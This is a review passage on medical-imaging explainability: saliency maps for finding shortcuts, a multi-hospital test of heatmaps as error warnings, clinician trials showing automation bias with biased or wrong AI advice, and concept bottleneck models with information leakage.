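### Sorting thousands of maps

To audit a model with saliency maps, experts have to review large sets of them by hand (*RoentMod*, 2025). *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that a shortcut may be rare and may appear in a different place each time. It proposes dividing every image into meaningful segments and listing each segment's average attribution in a table, which a developer can search for patterns such as high attribution on text.

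Another approach, spectral relevance analysis, sorts saliency maps into clusters so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it under conditions common in medicine, with little data and very few images that break the link between the shortcut and the label. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Explanations were more useful for correcting models. Methods based on them generally outperformed other correction methods, and the most consistent one added altered images to the training data. Several of these methods, however, require information about which images contain the shortcut.

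Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for the regions behind a shortcut that a developer already suspects. In their chest X-ray experiment, they trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on images chosen so that 90 percent of the women had an effusion and 90 percent of the men did not. On a balanced test set, accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst groups, depending on the type of network. After training on balanced data, the difference was 10 to 12 points.

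The method compares maps from the flawed network, the balanced network, and a network that recognizes sex. If the flawed network's map resembles the sex network's map in ways that the balanced network does not account for, the shared regions count as a shortcut. On the chest films, these regions were mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs. Achara and colleagues then grouped films with similar patterns and used some of them to estimate each group's error rate. Among the remaining films, the 20% with the highest estimated risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

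This looks useful for deciding which films to inspect, but it requires labels for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced network. A developer with both can already measure the gap in accuracy between men and women, so the maps mainly add the location of the supposed shortcut. Covering the supposed shortcut regions also had a weaker and less consistent effect across the five datasets than covering the regions relevant to the task.

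Knowing which part of an image a network used sometimes explains little. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can recognize a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. Even if a saliency map marked the right region, the developer might not be able to see what the network had found there.

### Warnings about a single film

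Saliency maps that help people predict a model's behavior may not help them understand its mistakes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports user tests in which maps from Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped participants predict what a biased classifier would do. But no attribution method helped participants understand failures on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, from November 2026, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether maps can warn of individual errors on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH films, then tested both on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, one for each possible finding on each film. A model flagged a finding when its score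 exceeded a threshold chosen at NIH. Between 47 and 66 percent of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and the hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

The maps located disease poorly. For 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline in 57.5 percent of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer. Radiologists who marked the same findings with a single point hit the outline in 88.8 percent of cases.

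A warning system cannot use such outlines, because nobody has drawn them for a new patient. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest, which they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers 60 percent of a film and contains 90 percent of the heat, $E$ is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly over the film, $E$ is 1. Software finds the region by outlining the lungs and heart, so $E$ can be calculated without a radiologist.

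If plausible maps went with correct outputs, correct flags would have higher enrichment than false ones. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags at every site. The table gives the AUC for separating correct flags from false ones by enrichment alone, and shows what enrichment added to a detector based on the model's confidence. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients, using the distance between the score and the threshold and how much the output changed when the film was mirrored.

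| Hospital | Model | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.484 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.487 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.618 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
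| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

These intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. Confidence, measured as distance from the threshold, was a better but still modest signal. For the convolutional network, it alone gave AUCs of 0.646 at NIH, 0.607 at Stanford and 0.685 in Hanoi.

Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi, although enrichment alone was informative there, because its link to correctness had reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. Keeping only the half of the flags with the highest enrichment raised the share of false alarms from 63.6 to 64.8 percent at NIH but lowered it from 56.6 to 50.3 percent in Hanoi. Keeping the most confident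 half in Hanoi would have lowered it further, to 42.1 percent. LIME and SHAP maps of the convolutional network showed the same reversal, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose that one hospital's flags for an enlarged heart are usually right and that their heat always falls in the chest. Enrichment would then look informative across all flags, even if it could not separate right flags for an enlarged heart from wrong ones. Within single findings, the convolutional network's enrichment was typically close to guessing at separating right flags from wrong ones at both NIH and Hanoi. Refitting the detector on local cases did not clearly improve how well it detected false alarms at any hospital. Refitting helped somewhat with missed findings at the two outside sites, where the AUC rose by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations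 of model and site.

Chapagai and colleagues replaced the weights in the final layer of each model with random ones. The new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer), so both models passed this weight-randomization test. The result shows that the maps depended on what the models had learned, but this did not make them useful for finding errors.

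### How a map adds up to the score

For one common design there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. It holds for networks that compute the score from the averages of their last feature maps, as the convolutional network in the three-site study does. With $Z$ cells in each feature map $A^k$, weights $w_k^c$ and a constant $b^c$, the score for class $c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}\right)$$

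The class activation map skips the averaging, so its value in one cell is $M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$. Adding up all the cells, and changing the order of the sums, gives

$$\sum_i\sum_j M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij} = Z\,(y^c - b^c)$$

The values in the class activation map therefore add up to $Z$ times the score without its constant. In the earlier toy classifier, which has four cells and no constant, the map has an 8 at the upper left and a −4 at the lower right. These add up to 4, or four times the score of 1. Dividing by 4 gives the Grad-CAM values before ReLU, 2 and −1, which add up to the score.

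If the hazy patch at the upper left is actually a harmless fold of skin, the 4 in the first feature map is a false sign of pneumonia, and it produces both the positive score and the hot spot. A doctor who takes the hot spot as confirmation of the score is counting the same evidence twice. ReLU makes this worse by removing the −1.

The total does not determine where the heat is, however. If the 4 moved to another cell, the map's average and the score would stay the same, but the hot spot would move too, perhaps to a marker outside the lungs. A doctor could therefore learn something from the location that the score does not show, but only an experiment can establish whether this happens. In the three-site study, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence among the flags, so it did add information, but not much about whether a flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident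 false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. The transformer does not average its feature maps in this way, so the derivation does not apply to it, but its maps were no better at detecting errors.

### Limits of the three-site study

Enrichment is a crude summary of a map because it records only whether the heat is in the chest. Heat on the wrong lung or on a chest tube therefore counts as plausible, though a radiologist might notice either. The study included no readers, so it cannot show what doctors would do with the maps at a new hospital. The explanation methods disagreed considerably, but the study did not assess this disagreement as a possible warning sign.

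The NIH labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from written reports. Some apparent false alarms at NIH may be real disease that the labels missed. Panels of radiologists produced the more reliable labels at Stanford and Hanoi, but Stanford had only 10 films with lung lesions and 16 with pneumothorax. The researchers also did not try attribution methods designed for transformers on the transformer model.

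### Direct tests for developers

The three-site study is evidence against using heatmaps as warnings about individual patients, but it provides little evidence against audits that use many films. For five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest than at NIH. A hospital might be able to track such averages to notice that its films differ from the training data. It would still need labeled cases to tell whether accuracy had changed, since the transformer's maps shifted in both directions.

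Once developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can test for it without a saliency map. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examined chest tubes as a possible shortcut by leaving out films that contained them, and performance fell on two large public datasets. This test requires only a record of which films contain a tube.

Developers can also edit the suspected feature and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand with the letters. Image generators now allow more complicated edits. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes a suspected variable, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and checks whether the diagnosis changes. This can expose a shortcut even when the test set has the same bias as the training data and ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. But the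 method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the variable and the image, which is unlikely to be strictly true of hospital data.

All of these tests can only check for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Saliency maps can suggest one when it is visible and stays in one place, as the letters and tokens did. Even if the maps look normal, the model may still depend on a blur, a scanner setting or another feature that heatmaps don't show.

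## Trials of explanations with clinicians

If a heatmap marks the wrong part of an X-ray, a clinician who notices the error could ignore the model's output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a randomized experiment with 457 clinicians that tested whether they do this.

### A randomized test with biased models

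The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's estimates for the three diseases. The estimates came from a standard model for three of these six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the estimates with or without heatmaps; 226 saw heatmaps and 231 did not.

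The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in these older patients. A clinician who understood the heatmap therefore had a fair chance of spotting the bias.

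Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or some good. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave about 4 points of the loss from the biased models. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did only 1.5 points better, and the intervals with and without heatmaps overlap heavily, so the evidence that heatmaps helped is weak.

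The experiment is good evidence that hospitals should not rely on heatmaps to protect clinicians like these from a biased model, but it cannot show why the maps failed. To benefit from the bone example, a doctor had to notice the marked bones, connect low density with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Some participants may have overlooked or misread the map. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

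The experiment did not include radiologists as a group, and they might do better because they look at X-rays all day. The participants judged written cases, so their mistakes harmed nobody. Half of the AI predictions came from biased models, probably far more than a clinician would meet in practice. The 11-point loss therefore measures what a biased model can do to the cases it affects, and does not predict the loss across a whole hospital.

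### What 51 imaging studies measured

Most other studies are much smaller. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. The median study had 10 clinicians. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of the studies, including Grad-CAM in 20.

The table counts only studies that measured an outcome explicitly, for example with a rating scale or a test of diagnostic accuracy.

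| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety or automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for understanding and trust come largely from clinicians' own ratings, and more trust is a benefit only when the model is right. Some of the positive results for diagnostic accuracy may be due to the model's predictions alone, because Ud Din and colleagues accept comparisons with no AI as well as with AI that gives no explanation.

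Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two had positive results, one using similar past cases and the other using arguments for and against a diagnosis. Neither result came from an ordinary heatmap. A study of 16 orthopaedists found no effect from coloured saliency maps. In a study of six clinicians, scores for named features and prototypes raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

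One of the two negative results, from a study of ten clinicians, is hard to interpret. The review reports 86 percent compliance with the model, but describes this figure once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and once as compliance with predictions across all explanation formats. That rate would be alarming if the cases were misclassified, but could be reasonable if most of the predictions were right.

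The reviewers first rated each study's risk of bias using five quality criteria, which depended on the type of study. Studies that met four or five criteria were rated low risk, those that met three moderate, and those that met two or fewer high. The reviewers then adjusted these ratings for the number of clinicians. Studies with fewer than 10 were always rated high risk, those with 10 to 19 were rated moderate, and those with 20 or more kept their original rating. The final ratings were 31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low. These add up to 52, so the review seems to have counted one study twice.

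The reviewers concede that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment guards against conclusions that depend on two or three enthusiastic doctors, but it does not account for how many cases each doctor reads or what the study measures. A careful experiment in which nine radiologists each read 300 films would be rated high-risk, while the studies rated low-risk include a survey of 97 clinicians that did not test diagnostic impact and a study of 118 participants who were not medical experts.

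The review also describes the field as having no randomized controlled trials. It does not cite Jabbour's experiment, although that experiment randomly assigned which clinicians saw and evaluated heatmaps on chest X-rays.

### Neurosurgeons and a map chosen for faithfulness

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues separated the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its heatmap. They asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, to read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and classify each as glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan, the surgeons first gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heatmap.

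The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which Jin and colleagues selected from 16 methods they had compared because it reflected the model's decision process most truthfully. The study is therefore a useful test of whether a heatmap chosen for faithfulness helps the reader.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and the heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The model alone scored 88 percent, so the surgeons gained by moving towards it and did not clearly outperform it. The review still counts this study as a positive result for accuracy, citing the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent.

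The heatmap changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. Surgeons in the study said the maps gave no explicit reasons and did not describe clinical features. This is consistent with the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues that a map shows which part of an image mattered to a prediction but not why. How good a map looked was also a poor guide to whether an individual prediction was correct. When surgeons rated the maps from 0 to 10 for agreement with their own judgement, the map for one correct prediction averaged 3.1 and the map for one incorrect prediction averaged 4.1.

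Two-thirds of the surgeons asked for a heatmap in fewer than 30 percent of cases, and five never asked for one. The surgeons were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model. That is a sensible use of time, but a surgeon who makes the same mistake as the model is therefore less likely to look at the map that might reveal it.

The fixed order limits what the study can show. The surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the map, and people may be reluctant to change an answer a second time. Showing the map together with the prediction might have had a larger effect, in either direction.

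### When an average hides the harm

Doctors should follow a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Anything that simply makes them agree with the model more often will therefore help when the model is right and harm when it is wrong. Their average accuracy will still improve as long as the model is usually right.

This happened in the neurosurgeons' decisions. The following table, based on figures from Jin and colleagues, shows how many decisions were correct when the model was right and when it was wrong.

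| | Surgeon alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56.2%) | 42 (47.2%) | 43 (48.3%) |
| All (759 decisions) | 626 (82.5%) | 654 (86.2%) | 659 (86.8%) |

The totals with AI are slightly lower than the published averages because those averages weight each surgeon equally and six surgeons dropped out early. Seeing the prediction led to 36 corrections and 8 new mistakes. Overall accuracy (bottom row) rose by 3.7 points, but accuracy on the scans the model had misread fell by 9 points.

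The heatmap did little to reduce these errors. After seeing the prediction, surgeons agreed with the model's wrong answer in 47 decisions. They corrected three of these after seeing the heatmap, but in two other decisions a surgeon who had rejected the wrong prediction switched to it.

Separate figures also help to predict what would happen if the model became less accurate. If $a$ is the share of outputs that are right, $g$ the gain in accuracy on those and $l$ the loss on the others, the overall change is

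$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l.$$

Here $g$ is 36 out of 670, or 5.4 points, and $l$ is 8 out of 89, or 9.0 points. With $a$ at 88 percent, the overall change is the gain of 3.7 points. The gain disappears when the model's accuracy falls to about 63 percent, and at 50 percent the surgeons would lose 1.8 points. These figures assume that the surgeons would respond to the predictions in the same way, but they might well become more suspicious of a model that made more mistakes. The estimate of $l$ is also rough, because the model misread only three of the 25 scans.

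Heatmaps could raise doctors' average accuracy while making them worse at catching a model's errors. In an invented example, a model reads 900 of 1,000 films correctly. Without heatmaps, doctors correctly diagnose 92 percent of those 900 films and 60 percent of the 100 that the model gets wrong, for a total of 888 (828 plus 60). Convincing heatmaps raise the first figure to 95 percent and lower the second to 40 percent, for a total of 895 (855 plus 40). Average accuracy rises from 88.8 to 89.5 percent, but doctors' mistakes on the films the model misreads increase from 40 to 60.

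Jabbour's comparison of standard and biased models comes close to separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the match isn't exact. A biased model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 will be right about those who have it, and a standard model also makes mistakes.

### Radiographers and a weak model

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reported results separately for correct and incorrect model outputs. They recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, mostly in the United Kingdom and Ireland, to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant judged three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21, first from the images alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

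The model had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, so it resembles a product that performs poorly when moved to a new hospital. The table gives the participants' accuracy in percent.

| Examinations | No AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Model wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
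| No abnormality | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

When the model was right, seeing its diagnosis raised accuracy, but seeing the heatmap made no difference. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell after the heatmap and again after the diagnosis. Over these two steps, students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 percent and qualified radiographers' from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. Students also said more often than radiographers that the heatmap had changed their minds.

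The clearest effect of the heatmap alone was to significantly lower accuracy on examinations with an abnormality, although adding the model's diagnosis then raised accuracy above its initial level. One possible reason is that participants saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so they had to guess whether a marked area was evidence of a fracture or of healthy bone.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The fall on wrong outputs was not statistically significant. Participants judged the heatmap for each image but the diagnosis for the whole examination, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain why accuracy was low even without AI.

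### More detail about breast cancer predictions

If one heatmap does not help, a developer might try adding more information. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists and 5 oncologists, increasingly detailed advice about breast images. The clinicians had to decide whether each image showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They began without AI and then went through four versions of it, with ten images for each:

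- the suggested diagnosis
- the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
- the same with an estimated location of the tumour
- the same with areas of high and low confidence in the location.

Clinicians were more accurate with any of the four versions than with no AI. With the bare suggestion they were right 73.6 percent of the time, and adding probabilities made almost no difference. Adding the location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points compared with the bare suggestion, and the most detailed version lowered it by 6.8 points. The most detailed version was also harder to understand and took longer to use. Trust did not differ significantly among the four.

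The tumour outlines came from a separate network trained to draw them, and were not saliency maps. They showed where the tumour might be rather than what had driven the diagnosis, so the study tested the effect of extra visual detail in general. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness or harder images could have lowered accuracy in the later rounds.

The review goes too far in treating this study as evidence that explanations make automation bias worse, and in counting it as the other negative result for safety. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, and the clinicians agreed with the AI less when they saw the most detailed version. The AI was right about 81 percent of the time in earlier testing, so the clinicians may have lost accuracy by rejecting good advice.

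### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Clinicians can follow wrong advice even without an explanation to persuade them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues examined this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with radiologists at three levels of experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were BI-RADS ratings of the breast findings, without saliency maps. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell significantly at every level of experience.

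The researchers controlled the suggestions, so they could choose when the supposed AI was wrong. This helps in measuring automation bias, but the results do not show how often a real product would mislead its users. They do give a reason to doubt that experience alone protects a radiologist from this bias.

A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) mentions several possible safeguards: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. But showing probabilities did not improve accuracy in the breast cancer experiment. Training may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

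In another mammography experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues summarize this experiment but left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

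AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cancers. A tool that marks only what it detects would show no heatmap or box over a cancer it missed, so its marks could not correct this kind of error.

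### What readers understand

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation influenced physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when they were unaware of it. In the experiment, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. The assistant was about as accurate as an expert. Asking doctors whether an explanation helped will not reveal an influence they did not notice. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, advised developers in an RSNA press release to consider how different explanations affect reliance on AI.

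Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an output. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues tested this in *Translating the machine*, using software that analyzes retinal scans for side effects of cancer drugs. The 27 participants were 10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 other ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists, though the review calls them all ophthalmologists. They first received an introduction to AI. According to Ud Din and colleagues' summary, comprehension differed significantly among six types of output, and participants often overestimated their understanding. This weakens the review's count of 25 positive results for understanding, to the extent that those results come from clinicians rating themselves.

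None of these experiments shows how much a reader gains from a more faithful explanation, because researchers rarely know how faithful an explanation of a real model is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the classifier. Their 200 participants looked at line graphs of values over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would call each one "Class A" or "Class B". None of the participants were clinicians, and the task had no medical content.

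A heatmap over each graph was meant to show which part had determined the AI's answer. It overlapped with the part that actually had by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Prior knowledge could not help, so participants who did well must have learned something about how the AI decided.

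Predictions were less accurate with 70 percent overlap than with a fully correct map, but 55 percent was no worse than 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Small improvements in a faithfulness score may therefore not affect the reader, though a larger error can. Baer and colleagues did not locate the exact threshold, and it could well differ for radiologists looking at X-rays.

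Even a fully correct map was often not enough for participants to understand how the AI decided. Only some of those who had one predicted the AI's answers much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the maps were fully correct, which a doctor using a real product cannot check.

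### Use with real patients

Very few studies have observed explanations during patient care. Ud Din and colleagues classify four of the 51 studies they reviewed as prospective clinical deployments, with real or nearly real patients. They give particular weight to one from the first wave of COVID-19. They say that its 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, but the original paper supports neither claim.

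*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a program installed at two emergency departments in Southern California. The program's network estimated the probability of consolidation at every pixel of a chest X-ray, and a coloured overlay displayed those estimates. The overlay was therefore the model's output, not an explanation from a second procedure such as Grad-CAM.

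The program analyzed 1,855 X-rays in about a month. Research assistants working remotely asked physicians three short questions about some of these X-rays and collected 202 responses from 24 senior physicians and 21 residents. In 41 responses, or 20 percent, the physician said that the overlay had contributed to a decision. Physicians could name several kinds of decision, and 12 responses mentioned treatment, 11 mentioned further tests and 6 mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the program, and some of those tests were positive.

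By the physicians' own account, the overlay affected some patients' care. Whether it made diagnoses more accurate is unknown, because Carlile and colleagues did not compare diagnoses with and without it. The survey was optional, and the physicians who answered may have been unusually keen on the tool or unusually critical of it. The researchers present the results as a starting point for a randomized trial.

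Another of the four deployments reported a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries at three centres. The review does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, so the improvement could have come from either or both, as in a comparison with no AI.

Large trials with real patients have tested AI support, but they have not isolated the effect of explanations. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women that compared AI support with standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. To measure what a heatmap adds, a trial would have to give both groups the same AI and only one group the heatmap.

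Ud Din and colleagues found hardly any data on whether explanations affect patient outcomes. None of the 51 studies they reviewed followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learned when to trust a model, stopped looking at the explanations, or became worse at reading images on their own.

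## Evidence on explanations other than saliency maps

Ud Din and colleagues found more encouraging results for explanations that use clinical concepts or similar cases than for heatmaps, but from far fewer studies. Of the 51 studies in their review, 11 tested example-based explanations and 6 tested concept-based ones. These explanations also need evidence of faithfulness, because a doctor can find a familiar term or a similar case convincing even if it did not influence the model's output.

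### Clinical concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named clinical features and then computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis on knee X-rays. The first part of the network, $g$, scores ten features that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, $f$, turns the ten scores into a grade from 0 to 3:

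$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A radiologist can read and change the scores. If a supposed bone spur is really a flaw in the image, she can correct its score and see how the grade changes. This shows how the model responds to the feature, but not how surgically removing a real spur would affect the knee.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with grades that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten features lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But when training gave the features too little weight, replacing the estimates with the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

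Developers can also search for concepts in a trained network by fitting a simple formula that predicts each feature from the network's internal numbers. On the knee X-rays, this method had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model. Even an accurate formula shows only that the network contains information about a feature such as bone spurs, not that the network uses that information to assign the grade.

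A bottleneck may offer some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share a feature such as a black wing, so the feature was only weakly associated with any one background. A hospital's marker could still influence the prediction of a medical concept if most patients with that feature came from the same hospital.

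### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose two patients both have bone spurs, but only the first has severe arthritis. The network might score the spurs at 0.97 for the first patient and 0.91 for the second, and $f$ could learn to use that difference to predict severity. The doctor would see "bone spurs" in both cases and not know that the score also encoded severity.

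The risk depends on how developers train the two parts. In independent training, they train $f$ on the radiologists' own feature grades. In sequential training, they train $g$ first, then train $f$ on its scores. In joint training, they train both parts together, so training can adjust $g$'s scores to improve $f$'s prediction of the diagnosis.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for leakage on the same knee X-rays by giving models only one of the ten features. The table shows the typical error in grades.

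| What the second part receives | One feature | All ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Estimates, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Estimates, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Estimates, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

A score that estimates only one feature should predict severity about as well as the feature itself. With one feature, the jointly trained models did much better than that and came close to their result with all ten, so their single score must have carried other information about severity. The true grades for all ten features give an error of only 0.16 (last column), so most of the error in normal use comes from reading the features off the X-ray, which is a good reason to let radiologists check them.

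Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true feature, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it and $Y$ is the diagnosis. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The same paper argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model without leakage has to ignore anything unlisted and loses accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to predict well when a user replaces all the concepts with their true values, so that corrections work despite the leakage. But the doctor still cannot see what else affected the output, so the explanation remains incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if the list is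 incomplete. This seems too strong, because if a prediction depends only on the listed concepts, they explain it completely, even when it is wrong.

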